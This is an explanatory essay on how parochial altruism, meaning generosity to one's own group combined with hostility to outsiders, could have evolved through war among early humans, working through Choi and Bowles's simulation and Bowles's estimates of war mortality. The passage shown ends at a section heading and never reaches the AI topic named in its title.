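# Parochial Altruism in Humans and the Prospect of It in AI Systems

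## What is parochial altruism, and why is it an evolutionary puzzle?

Parochial altruism is behaviour in which someone sacrifices his own interests to help his group by acting with hostility toward another group. The clearest cases occur in war. On 17 September 1944, German troops attacked American positions near Raddon-et-Chapendu in eastern France. Harold Messerschmidt, a twenty-year-old sergeant, led and encouraged his men through the attack and died that day. The United States awarded him the Medal of Honor, its highest military decoration.

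His conduct combined altruism with parochialism. Altruism is behaviour that benefits others but leaves the actor worse off overall. Parochialism is hostility toward members of other groups, including the refusal of profitable dealings with them. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) named the combination "parochial altruism". Either trait can occur without the other. Donating blood is altruistic but involves no hostility toward anyone. A shopkeeper who turns away foreign customers is parochial but not altruistic, because he loses the sale without helping his neighbours.

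### Costs, motives and two kinds of bias

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically when it benefits other organisms and lowers its own expected number of offspring, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003). This definition does not require any intention to help. The entry's examples include vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to group members that have found no food. Psychological altruism, by contrast, is the wish to help another for that other's sake. A mother who loves her child has this wish, but raising her own offspring is not biological altruism because it does not lower her reproductive success.

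Moral emotions such as empathy, loyalty, guilt and anger at wrongdoing connect the two senses of altruism, because they move people to help, keep commitments or punish. Natural selection affects a motive only through the behavior that the motive produces. For example, a soldier who cannot bear to abandon his friends will hold his position without thinking about anyone's descendants.

Choi and Bowles count a soldier as an altruist if he could expect more offspring by hanging back, even though in fighting he also defends himself and shares in any victory he helps to win. In their simulation of early human groups, a fighter could expect far more offspring by hanging back. Because armies punish desertion and honour courage, Messerschmidt's case illustrates the definition without being a pure instance of it.

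A second distinction concerns the treatment of outsiders. Call the people whom an actor treats as his own the in-group, and those whom he treats as outsiders the out-group. In-group favouritism means treating insiders better than outsiders, whether or not anyone harms the outsiders. Out-group hostility means paying a cost, or passing up a gain, in order to make outsiders worse off. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, put the difference into a formula for how much a person values an outcome:

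u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

Here x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ that of a typical insider and xₒ that of a typical outsider. The weights α and γ measure how much the person cares about insiders and outsiders, respectively. Favouritism requires only that γ be smaller than α. For example, someone with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.2 favours insiders but still wishes outsiders well. Hostility, which Böhm and colleagues call "outgroup hate", requires a negative γ, which means the person counts a loss to outsiders as a gain.

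The same shot protects a comrade and injures an enemy, so taking part in battle may express love of one's own side, hatred of the other or some of each, as *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out. We cannot tell from Messerschmidt's death what he felt about Germans. Favouritism towards one's own group and hostility to others may not always occur together. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism*, define the phenomenon as the combination of the two and, after reviewing the data, describe it as highly variable across individuals, situations and groups.

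### Why selection should remove both traits

Even a two-player game, the prisoner's dilemma, shows the problem with altruism. Each player decides whether to help the other. Suppose that a player who helps loses 1 unit and the other player gains 3. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gains nothing. But a player who withholds help from a helpful partner gains 3, and the partner loses 1. Whatever the other player does, a player ends up 1 unit better off by withholding help.

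The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four people hold 10 units each and can put them into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with 20. If three contribute and one holds back, the contributors end with 15 and the holdout with 25. In general, each contribution costs the contributor c and creates a total benefit b, shared equally among n people. The group gains from every contribution because b is larger than c, but each contributor would end with more by keeping his money because his share of the benefit, b/n, is smaller than c.

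If the payoffs are offspring who take after their parents, those who hold back have more children than those who contribute, so the contributors' share of the group shrinks in every generation. This is within-group selection, the change that results when some members of a group reproduce more than others.

Parochialism also lowers a person's payoff. Someone who is hostile to neighbouring groups gives up trade with them, alliances, and their help in a bad year, and he may be killed. Tolerant members of his own group keep these advantages. The parochial altruist loses out both by being generous to his group and by being hostile to others, so selection for higher payoffs should eliminate him faster than anyone else.

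In *The Descent of Man* (2nd ed., 1874), Darwin saw both the puzzle and a possible solution. He imagined two tribes in the same country, alike except that one had a greater number of courageous, sympathetic and faithful members, who warned and defended each other. That tribe would conquer the other. A tribe with even more such members would later conquer it, and so the social virtues would slowly spread. But he also asked how so many members of any one tribe came to have these virtues in the first place. A man who died rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children "to inherit his noble nature", and war would tend to kill more of the brave than of the rest.

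Darwin partly explained altruism by life within the tribe. He argued that people learn that those who help others are commonly helped in return, and that love of praise and fear of blame can lead a man to make sacrifices when instinct alone would not. He also thought that habits of benevolence practised over generations probably tend to be inherited, an idea that later biology has given little support. But his main explanation was competition between tribes. He argued that high morality gives a tribe an immense advantage over other tribes, even though it gives an individual little or no advantage over his neighbours.

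In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) trace the modern hypothesis back to this passage. But Darwin explained only half of it. He took the "never-ceasing wars" between tribes as given and asked how they would affect people's character, without asking why people became so hostile to outsiders even though hostility harms those who show it.

### Two groups of one hundred

Darwin's idea needs between-group selection, which is change that happens because some groups grow, survive or replace others. Whether it can outweigh selection within groups depends on the numbers. The following example simplifies one from *Unto Others* (Sober and Wilson, 1998). *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys, 2003) reprints and criticises the original example.

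Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Everyone has 10 offspring plus a bonus of 5 times the altruist share of their group, but altruists have 1 fewer. In the group with 80 altruists the bonus is 4, so non-altruists have 14 offspring and altruists have 13. In the group with 20 the bonus is 1, so non-altruists have 11 and altruists have 10. (This is a public goods game with b = 5, c = 1 and n = 100.) Altruists have fewer offspring than non-altruists in both groups, so their share falls from 80% to 78.8% in the first and from 20% to 18.5% in the second.

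But the mostly altruistic group produces 1,320 offspring and the other only 1,080. Of these 2,400 offspring, 1,240 are altruists, so the altruists' share of the whole population has risen from 50% to 51.7%, although it fell within each group. Sober and Wilson's own version gives 51.6%, because in it an altruist gets no benefit from his own contribution.

With 60 and 40 altruists the result reverses.

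| | 80 and 20 altruists | 60 and 40 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of the more altruistic group | 1,320 (78.8% altruists) | 1,240 (58.1% altruists) |
| Offspring of the less altruistic group | 1,080 (18.5% altruists) | 1,160 (37.9% altruists) |
| Altruists overall, before and after | 50% → 51.7% | 50% → 48.3% |
| F_ST | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Costs, benefits and the overall starting share of altruists are the same in both columns. Only the difference between the groups has changed, which F_ST measures. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, defines F_ST as the variance in a trait between groups divided by its total variance. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform and the groups differ. When half the population is altruistic, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Groups at 80% and 20% each lie 0.3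 from the average, so the variance between them is 0.3² = 0.09, and F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. For groups at 60% and 40%, F_ST is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

The rule behind both columns has two steps. The first is to count offspring. Let p be the altruist share of the whole population, w̄ the mean number of offspring, and w_A and w_N the means for altruists and non-altruists. The altruist share then changes by p(1 − p)(w_A − w_N)/w̄.

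The second step is to find the gap between w_A and w_N. In the 80-and-20 case the average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruistic, since 80 of the hundred altruists have the good company and 20 the bad. The average non-altruist lives in a group that is 32% altruistic. The difference, 0.36, equals F_ST, and this holds for any set of groups. Altruists therefore gain b × F_ST from better company and lose c by their own generosity, which gives

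Δp = p(1 − p)(b × F_ST − c) / w̄

When F_ST is 0.36, the bracket is 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8. The mean offspring number is 12, so the share rises by 0.25 × 0.8/12, or 1.7 percentage points. When F_ST is 0.04, the bracket is −0.8 and the share falls by the same amount.

Altruism therefore spreads only if F_ST exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 here. This condition is hard to meet. If chance alone sorted people into groups of 100, F_ST would average about 0.01. The values of c and b in this example are invented, so 0.2 is not a universal threshold, but every F_ST estimate that Bowles lists for foraging peoples is below it.

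The difference between groups also has to last or recur. If the two groups stayed apart forever, the share of altruists in each would fall until none remained. In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups merge after each round and divide again, and something must keep making the division uneven.

### Group selection or kin selection?

Biologists have argued for decades over what to call this kind of process. Before the 1960s, many appealed loosely to the good of the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, group selection fell into disrepute after G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that it was an inherently weak force. Kin selection offered another explanation of altruism. Relatives tend to share genes, so a gene for helping can spread if the benefit to relatives, weighted by relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses.

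Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that an equation by George Price largely resolves the dispute. Price expressed selection as the covariance between a trait and fitness, or the extent to which bearers of the trait leave more offspring. One can split that covariance into a part between groups and a part within groups, or into the effect of a trait on its bearer and the effect of the bearer's companions, and get the same total either way.

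In the example, the group and kin accountings give the same result. With 80 altruists in one group and 20 in the other, the part between groups is (b − c) × F_ST = 1.44 and the part within groups is −c × (1 − F_ST) = −0.64, for a total of 0.8. In the kin accounting, relatedness is 0.36, so the benefit is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, and subtracting the cost of 1 also gives 0.8. Relatedness here means only that altruists have more altruists around them than other people do, and common ancestry is one of several ways that can happen. The conversion between the two accountings is routine, and *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* uses it for a trait unrelated to war. It also works for traits that aren't genetic, such as habits, because Price's equation covers anything that leaves more or fewer copies.

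Biologists still disagree about the two approaches, even though the totals are equal. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most biologists regard them as formally equivalent, but that a growing number dissent. One objection, made in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, is that Price's equation only records the change over one generation and does not model any process in groups. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues more moderately that dividing the change into two terms can tell us about causes, but only if the terms match the process that produced it.

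Gildenhuys objects that Sober and Wilson's calculation includes no value for "group fitness", and that their groups produce only individuals, who then mix, and not new groups. This seems right about the two groups of one hundred. It has less force against Bowles's model, where groups that survive a contest occupy the land of groups that fail and then split into daughter groups. Both sides can accept the rise from 50% to 51.7%, since they dispute only its cause. They also agree that altruists must meet other altruists more often than non-altruists do.

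The example also favours altruism by letting the more cooperative group grow larger. Suppose instead that each group's land can feed only 100 people. Both groups then shrink back to 100 after every generation, however many children they have, and the overall share of altruists falls to 48.7%, the plain average of 78.8% and 18.5%. Bowles builds this harsher assumption into his model, and so do Choi and Bowles. Under it, Darwin's faithful tribe gains nothing in the long run from being faithful unless it also acquires more land, and it may have to take that land from neighbours who already occupy it.

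## How could helping insiders and fighting outsiders evolve together?

Choi and Bowles's simulation of early foragers models how war and people's characters affect each other, whereas Darwin asked only how war affects character. In the simulation, the characters of two groups' members affect whether the groups fight, and the fighting affects whose children inherit the land.

In this simulation, altruism and parochialism can spread together, but neither lasts on its own. Altruists without hostile companions never go to war, so they lose out by being generous and gain no territory. Hostile people without altruists lose the benefits of trade and have nobody willing to fight for them.

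### Four types of people

Each person carries two hypothetical genes, and each gene has two variants. One gene makes its bearer an altruist or a non-altruist, and the other makes him parochial or tolerant. The combinations give four types:

- Parochial altruists contribute to their group, are hostile to other groups, and fight.
- Tolerant altruists contribute to their group and trade with outsiders, but do not fight.
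- Parochial non-altruists help to bring on conflicts and leave the fighting to others.
- Tolerant non-altruists trade with outsiders and contribute nothing at home.

The model's population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. Counting the other generations, a group has about 78 people, roughly three foraging bands, and the whole population has about 1,560. Choi and Bowles think this was a common size for a people with a shared language in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 10,000 years ago. The "outsiders" in the model are therefore more like neighboring groups who speak the same language than like foreigners.

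Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, start everyone off as a tolerant non-altruist. Each generation then goes through the same events:

1. Every group meets one other group, peacefully or with hostility, and a hostile meeting may lead to war.
2. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead.
3. The members of each group play a public goods game with each other.
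4. Members have children in proportion to their share of the group's payoffs, and each group again has 26 members.
5. The parents die, and a quarter of the new generation moves to randomly chosen groups.

In Choi and Bowles's model, people mate at random within their group, and a child is equally likely to inherit each gene from either parent. If a parochial altruist has a child with a tolerant non-altruist, the child is equally likely to be any of the four types. This rule keeps separating altruism from hostility, which works against the result Choi and Bowles were looking for. Each child also has a 0.5% chance of getting a random type through mutation.

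### What each type earns in peacetime

An altruist gives up c = 0.01 to create a benefit of b = 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. If two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member also gains g = 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. Parochial members gain nothing from outsiders.

In this example, group i has 15 parochial altruists, 5 parochial non-altruists, 3 tolerant altruists and 3 tolerant non-altruists. It meets group j, which has 10 parochial altruists, 4 parochial non-altruists and 12 tolerant members. In the table, a is the share of altruists in a person's own group (18/26 in group i) and t is the number of tolerant people in the other group (12 in group j).

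| Type | Payoff if the groups meet peacefully | In group i |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | ba − c | 0.004 |
| Parochial non-altruist | ba | 0.014 |
| Tolerant altruist | ba − c + gt | 0.016 |
| Tolerant non-altruist | ba + gt | 0.026 |

Here, tolerance raises an individual's payoff by 0.012, and contributing lowers it by c − b/n, or about 0.009. The parochial altruist contributes and is not tolerant, so it forgoes both amounts and has the lowest payoff.

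These payoffs must be added to some baseline, because otherwise an altruist in a group with few altruists would have a negative share of the births. If the baseline is 1, an altruist gives up a little under 1% of his expected offspring by contributing.

Because group size is fixed, the public good does not help altruism spread, and any evolutionary advantage altruism has must come from war.

### One encounter, step by step

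The chance that groups i and j meet peacefully is the product of their shares of tolerant members, 6/26 × 12/26, or about 0.11. The chance of hostility is therefore about 0.89.

If two groups are hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between the shares of fighters in each group, which here is 15/26 − 10/26, or 0.19. Choi and Bowles chose this rule because human groups, like those of other primates, tend to avoid damaging fights with equals. Multiplying this figure by the chance of hostility gives a 17% chance of war in this encounter. Hostile groups that do not fight only forgo trade.

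If the groups go to war, the side with more fighters wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap. Group i therefore wins with probability 0.60, and otherwise the war is a draw.

Each fighter has a 14% chance of dying, whatever the outcome. On average, this kills 2.1 fighters in i and 1.4 in j. If i wins, each survivor in j then faces a 48% chance of death, which is 2.5 times the gap. This kills about 12 more people, bringing j's losses to half its members. Children of couples from i then fill the empty places in both groups.

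A fighter in i has a 2.4% chance of dying in this encounter (0.17 × 0.14). If he didn't fight, he would have no chance of dying, because the stronger side loses only fighters. With a baseline payoff of 1, the risk of battle reduces his expected payoff by more than twice as much as his contributions at home do. The table lists a loss of 0.012 from giving up trade, but the groups have only an 11% chance of trading, so his expected loss from parochialism is about 0.001.

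The comparison is closer in group j. A fighter there has a 6.6% chance of dying, counting both the battle and the killing that follows defeat. If he refused to fight, the gap between the groups would widen, making war, defeat and a large massacre more likely, and his chance of dying would rise to 7.3%. For someone on the weaker side, then, fighting can be close to self-defence. Choi and Bowles report, though, that in most states of the population, a person who became a parochial altruist would lose more than c.

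### Which wars spread the trait?

A victory for i over j increases parochial altruism only slightly. If we assume for simplicity that newcomers have the same mix of types as the surviving winners, the number of fighters in the two groups combined rises from 25 before the war to about 25.6 after it. If the war is a draw, the number falls to about 23. The average over both outcomes is slightly below 25, so a war between groups this closely matched tends to reduce the number of fighters.

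The result is very different when i meets a group with only 4 fighters. The gap is now 11/26, or 0.42, and 2.5 times the gap is more than 1. If i wins, nobody in the other group survives, and i's children take over all 26 places. The two groups began with 19 fighters between them. They have about 28 after a victory, and about 25 on average across victories and draws.

One-sided wars therefore account for most of the spread of parochial altruism, and the rule for starting wars makes them more common. Groups with equal numbers of fighters never fight each other, while a group with many fighters often attacks a group with few. As a result, groups full of parochial altruists get most of the benefits of victory, and the other three types suffer most of the deaths from defeat. This pattern, which Choi and Bowles call assortment, meets the condition from the example of two groups of one hundred,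 where altruism could spread only if its benefits went disproportionately to other altruists.

In Choi and Bowles's model, assortment results only from which groups fight each other and which groups trade. They exclude kinship and people choosing companions like themselves, which are often sources of assortment. Mating within the group is random, and a quarter of each generation moves to another group.

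### Two lasting states

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the population spends most of its time in or near one of two states. Choi and Bowles ran the simulation ten times from each of 100 different mixtures of altruists and parochials, for 5,000 generations a run. They also did runs of 50,000 generations.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
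| Parochial altruists | 4% | two-thirds |
| Hostile encounters | 24% | three-quarters |

In *The Sharp End of Altruism*, a commentary published with the paper, Arrow (2007) described the inhabitants of the two states as "selfish traders" and "generous warriors" (quoted in Bownds, 2007, *Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*).

The figure of three-quarters is lower than the model's rule implies. If two-thirds of the population are parochial altruists, at most a third are tolerant, and two groups should meet peacefully only about one time in nine. The paper does not discuss the difference, which matters little to the main result because most hostile encounters do not lead to war.

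In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population die in war in each generation. In the worked encounter, a war between i and j kills about 10.6 of their 52 members on average, or 20%. If that were typical, war in about 18% of encounters would produce the 3.6% death rate. This fits Arrow's remark that war in 10 to 20% of encounters is enough. Choi and Bowles point out that the death rate is less than a third of their estimate from archaeology and ethnography, so their result does not require unusually deadly warfare.

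### Why peace lasts, and why war does

How much a person loses by being parochial depends on how other people behave. A tolerant person gains from trade only if his group and the other group meet peacefully, and he gains more if the other group has many tolerant members. Trade brings him about 0.016 per generation when 85% of everyone is tolerant, but less than 0.0001 when 15% are. A hostile person therefore loses much more in the peaceful state than in the warlike state, where he loses almost nothing because there is hardly any trade.

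Peaceful exchange also produces assortment. Groups trade with each other only when both have many tolerant members, so the gains go mainly to people in tolerant groups. Those people then have more children than their parochial neighbours. The non-altruists among them do best, since they gain from trade without contributing to the common pool.

Parochial altruists also have trouble spreading when they are rare. A typical group in the peaceful state has one of them. If a group with three meets a group with none, the chance of war is only about 3%. A group with 13 would go to war with the same neighbour nearly 30% of the time and, if it won, would replace that neighbour entirely. Chance matings, migration and mutation therefore have to increase the number of parochial altruists in a group before conquest can spread them further.

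This explains why the population changes state rarely but quickly. A shift from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Choi and Bowles suggest that these shifts may partly explain how modern humans spread from Africa as far as Australia in no more than 10,000 years. That is speculation, since other advantages could also have let some groups expand rapidly.

The population also moves from war back to peace. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are evenly matched and seldom fight. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population, because groups then differ more in strength. If wars become rare, parochial altruists still bear the burden of their generosity but gain no land, so their numbers fall. This decline usually makes groups unequal again, which leads to more wars and restores the number of parochial altruists.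 But a run of chance events can reduce their numbers too far for them to recover, and trade then makes tolerance advantageous again.

### What happens when the numbers change

Larger groups and more migration reduce both parochial altruism and deaths in war. Large groups differ less by chance than small ones, just as the share of heads varies less across sets of a hundred coin tosses than across sets of ten, and migration mixes the groups further. Groups then have more similar shares of fighters, so there are fewer wars, and each war replaces people with others much like them.

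Killing more of the losers has the opposite effect, because each victory then opens more places for the winners' children. As the death rate among fighters rises from a low level, a larger share of the population at first dies in war. When the rate is very high, few parochial altruists survive, so few wars occur and the share falls.

Choi and Bowles found that plausible changes in the cost and benefit of altruism make little difference, as the worked encounter would suggest. The benefit cancels out because all members of a group share it, and the cost is small compared with a 14% chance of death in battle.

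The stability of the warlike state in the model does not show how much of human history was warlike. Choi and Bowles used runs of 50,000 generations to find out where the model settles. At 25 years per generation, that is 1.25 million years, far longer than our species has existed. Real populations had much less time and lived through changes in climate, population size and technology that the model leaves out.

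### Do only altruists fight?

The model makes the number of fighters equal to the number of parochial altruists. There is one reason to think the real number of fighters is higher and another to think it is lower.

First, people who are not altruists may also fight, whether for plunder, for a reputation, or because their neighbours will punish them if they stay at home. If a group can bring its selfish members into battle, its strength no longer depends on its share of altruists, and victory does less to spread altruism. Rewarding and punishing fighters may still require some public spirit, since it takes effort, but it is usually less dangerous than fighting. A model of it would therefore need different assumptions about what people lose by doing it.

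Second, tolerant altruists in the model do not fight even when another group attacks them. The model leaves out people who would gladly trade with foreigners but would also risk their lives to defend their home, though such people seem common. If the simulation included them, a tolerant group could have as many defenders as a parochial group has warriors. Evenly matched groups do not go to war in the model, so the tolerant group could keep its land and its trade. I doubt that parochialism would do nearly as well against such neighbours, but someone would have to rerun the simulation to find out.

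### Is one kind of altruism enough?

In the model, the same gene leads a person to share at home and to risk his life in battle. Everyday generosity has no evolutionary benefit of its own, so it spreads only because it comes with a willingness to fight.

*Ancestral War and the Evolutionary Origins of "Heroism"* tests what happens when helping insiders and fighting outsiders can evolve separately. It compares a specialised trait, heroism, which only leads people to risk their lives fighting for the group, with a general altruism that promotes both heroism and other self-sacrificing help. In two simulations, war selected strongly for heroism but only weakly for general altruism. A likely reason is that general altruists make sacrifices all the time, while heroes make them only during war.

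If heroism is a separate trait, war may explain why people die for their comrades but not why they share food with them. Choi and Bowles's general altruism does well partly because it requires so little sacrifice day to day. But heroism faces some of the same constraints as parochial altruism. In a mathematical model in the same paper, heroism evolves more readily when groups are small and many people in defeated groups die.

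A model by Lehmann and Feldman divides the traits differently. *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Khan, 2008) reproduces the abstract, which says that belligerence makes a man's group more likely to try to conquer another, and bravery makes the attempt more likely to succeed. Both traits put him at a disadvantage. Belligerence resembles Choi and Bowles's parochialism, but bravery need not go with generosity at home. The link between hostility and courage in war therefore has stronger theoretical support than the link between hostility and kindness to insiders in general.

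### What happens to the losers?

Winning spreads the winners' genes only because their children replace the losers who die. If the losers fled and joined other groups, many of their genes would survive, and the winners would gain less from the same battle. The simulation's results depend heavily on the death rate among losers.

Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which the victors kill fewer of the losers, and the winning fighters have children with the survivors. This favours parochial altruism more strongly than the main version does, because only fighters gain this chance to reproduce. In the main version, any surviving member of the winning group can be a parent of the settlers who replace the losers, including those who stayed at home.

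The alternative also changes who gains from fighting. If victorious fighters have extra children, they receive part of the benefit of their own bravery, so their fighting is less clearly altruistic. It would be a mistake to treat this version as extra support for the evolution of self-sacrifice without accounting for that benefit.

### Genes, learning and living people

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, or that single genes could produce behaviour as complex as helping others and taking part in lethal conflict. They claim only that if people had a genetic predisposition to war, it could have evolved together with altruism in this way.

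Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible, after heavy criticism of the assumptions Choi and Bowles used to fit their model to early human life. But a similar process could work through learning, with preferences changing within a lifetime or over a few generations. Böhm and colleagues tested this cultural version in five studies with 1,121 participants.

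Researchers measured altruism by asking people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. To measure parochialism, they asked the same people to divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing for themselves, so that selfishness would not affect the result. The two preferences were distinct, and each helped to predict which German football fans and American party supporters would pay to harm the rival group.

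The model also implies that conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial. The evidence for this is mixed. Among the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who often fight their neighbours, 54% of participants near the border had recently been involved in violent conflict, compared with 16% in the interior. Those near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom but no more parochial. In an American sample, people were more parochial towards groups with which they saw more conflict, but no more altruistic. Neither study assigned people to conflict at random, so other differences may have affected the results.

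The model also doesn't account for the American result, in which the same person favoured insiders more strongly against some out-groups than against others. In the simulation, a parochial person is equally hostile to every other group. If people can choose which groups to oppose, they can also form alliances, and alliances would change which groups are strong enough to attack.

The mix of types does not look much like either of the model's lasting states. Across the five studies, 43% of the measurements showed someone who was equally generous to insiders and outsiders. Only 14% showed someone who was generous to insiders and moderately favoured them over outsiders. The first type resembles the tolerant altruist, who is rare in both states of the simulation. These results don't refute the model, because students and football fans dividing small sums of money are very different from Pleistocene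 foragers risking death. But they don't support the idea that altruism in living people usually comes with parochialism. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* likewise describes the evidence that the two occur together as mixed, in both small-scale and industrialised societies.

Choi and Bowles say that anyone drawing conclusions about present behaviour from their model would have to add cultural learning, including the influence of peers and of adults other than parents. Teaching, chance exposure and other parts of upbringing, they argue, can readily redirect or even override human parochialism. Learning would also change how the traits spread. A defeated people can adopt the victors' customs without dying, and their children can give those customs up without waiting 200 generations.

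## Was war among early humans deadly enough to favour altruism?

Choi and Bowles's simulation shows that war could have favoured altruism if early groups fought often enough and differed enough from each other. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, used data on foragers to ask whether early groups did, and how much altruism could harm the altruist and still spread.

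He measures the cost, c, as a share of a person's expected offspring. At a cost of 0.03, an altruist expects 3% fewer offspring than a non-altruist in the same group. This is a heavy disadvantage over time. Suppose altruists outnumber non-altruists nine to one, and nothing offsets the cost. The ratio of altruists to non-altruists then shrinks by 3% each generation. Non-altruists outnumber altruists nine to one after about 150 generations, which is less than 4,000 years at 25 years per generation.

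### The largest cost altruism can carry

In Bowles's model, a group sometimes fights a decisive war. The winners take the losers' land and split into two groups, and the losers die out. Altruists raise their group's chance of winning but help it in no other way. Altruism then spreads if

F_ST / (1 − F_ST) > c / (2kλ_A) − 1/n

- F_ST is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups.
- k is the chance that a group fights a decisive war in a given generation.
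- λ_A measures how much altruists improve the chance of winning. If it is 2, a group with 5 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of the time instead of 50%.
- n is the number of people of one generation in the group.

The 2 is there because a group that wins doubles in size, while a group that loses disappears. Solving for the cost gives the largest value at which altruism can still spread:

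c* = 2kλ_A × [F_ST / (1 − F_ST) + 1/n]

Nobody can observe k for prehistoric groups, so Bowles infers it from the share of deaths caused by war. Half of the groups that fight a decisive war lose and die out, so k is twice that share. The share averages 14% in his data, so k is 0.28, or about one decisive war every 90 years.

The median F_ST in his data is 0.075, and he sets λ_A at 2 and n at 26 in his examples. With these values, c* is 1.12 × (0.081 + 0.038), or about 0.13, so altruism could spread even if it reduced people's expected offspring by about 13%.

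The altruist recovers part of this cost because he shares in his group's better chance of survival. In a group of 26, that benefit is worth about 0.04 to him. Leaving out the 1/n term removes the benefit and gives about 0.09, the largest net loss that altruism could survive. The 0.09 figure is the better measure of self-sacrifice, since a trait that costs the altruist 0.04 and returns 0.04 to him involves no sacrifice.

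Bowles calculated c* for three neighbouring peoples in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where researchers have measured both deaths in war and genetic differences. The first row of the table uses the averages from his whole data set.

| | Deaths due to war | F_ST | Largest cost | Largest net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 14% | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.091 |
| Murngin | 20.7% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.069 |
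| Tiwi | 10.0% | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

Unlike general altruism, heroism puts a person at a disadvantage only during war. Bowles imagines a brave warrior who has a 20% chance of dying if his side wins, while his less brave companions all survive. If his side loses, they all die. When war causes 14% of deaths, his expected loss from bravery is 0.028, about a third of the largest net loss in the first row.

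Rarer wars would not change that comparison. The warrior would run the risk less often, and his group would gain from his bravery less often, so the loss and the limit would shrink together. The trait would still spread, but more slowly. The death rate matters much more for general altruism, because general altruists keep making everyday sacrifices when there is no war.

### Where the numbers come from

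Bowles examined 34 archaeological and ethnographic sources. He left out farmers, herders and people who hunted on horseback. He kept settled foragers because he thinks people in rich areas probably settled for at least part of the year before farming began. He judged 14 sources unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, though he corrected the figures in three of them. He also excluded skeletal evidence from sites with fewer than ten people. That left 15 archaeological estimates and 8 from ethnography and history.

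The archaeological and ethnographic estimates both average 14%, but individual estimates vary widely. The archaeological ones range from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley. The ethnographic ones range from 4% among the Anbara to 30% among the Aché of Paraguay. Excluding Jebel Sahaba, the highest estimate, would lower the overall average only to about 12%.

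A more serious weakness is that nine of the 15 archaeological estimates come entirely from the past 7,000 years, long after the Pleistocene ended. Two of the oldest, from neighbouring sites in Nubia, put the share of deaths due to war at 46% and 3%.

Bowles discusses biases that could make the archaeological evidence overstate or understate deaths from war. Highly mobile foragers often left their dead unburied, so skeletons from cemeteries come mostly from people who moved less. Archaeologists may also be keener to publish signs of violence than their absence. On the other hand, many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars reached bone. Marked bones may also be lost. In one large Californian collection, more than 90% of each person's bones are missing on average.

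Inferring decisive wars from death counts is also doubtful. Bowles thinks most early conflict consisted of intermittent hostilities with occasional casualties, but his calculation treats the deaths as if they came from wars that wiped out whole groups. Suppose two groups raid each other for years, and each loses five people but neither gains land. Those ten deaths do nothing to spread altruism. Bowles points out that death counts leave out some effects of war, because people who lose their territory may later die or raise fewer children, but nobody knows which error is larger.

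### Were most killings acts of war?

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, searched early ethnographies of 21 mobile forager societies for every killing described. They expected to find little war because bands were small, people had relatives in neighbouring bands, no leader could order anyone to fight, there was little stored food to steal, and people who quarrelled could move apart.

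Fry and Söderberg found 148 lethal events. Of the 135 with clear information about killers and victims, 55% involved one killer and one victim. Men killed rivals over women, families avenged murdered relatives, and some people died in quarrels over insults or stolen honey. About a third of the events (50) arose from disputes between groups, but 38 of those involved the Tiwi, one of the 21 societies studied. In the other 20 societies, the share was only about 15%. They concluded that most of the killings were homicides rather than acts of war.

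Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that his model depends on a different measure, the share of all deaths caused by conflict between groups. If 30% of people die by violence and a third of those deaths occur in group conflicts, most killings are homicides, but group conflict still causes 10% of all deaths. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the Tiwi, who are by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample but whose share of deaths due to war, 10%, is below Bowles's average.

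Bowles also objects to excluding killings with personal motives, because several men who help a friend kill his rival in another group have still cooperated to kill an outsider. He is right that selection depends on the results of a killing, not its motive. But in his model those results include taking the losers' land, and Fry and Söderberg found very few lethal disputes over resources.

Their count also left out any warfare that an ethnographer described without recording specific killings, as Glowacki (2024) points out in *The controversial origins of war and peace*. The only lethal event counted for the Yukaghir of Siberia is a case of cannibalism during starvation, but the same ethnographic source describes night watches against raids, attacks on camps and the capture of girls. The source for the Andaman Islanders describes dawn attacks in which raiders shot as many men as they could.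 Glowacki also cites a reanalysis by Hames that removed unclear cases and attributed 50.8% of the deaths to violence between groups.

### Do recent foragers resemble early ones?

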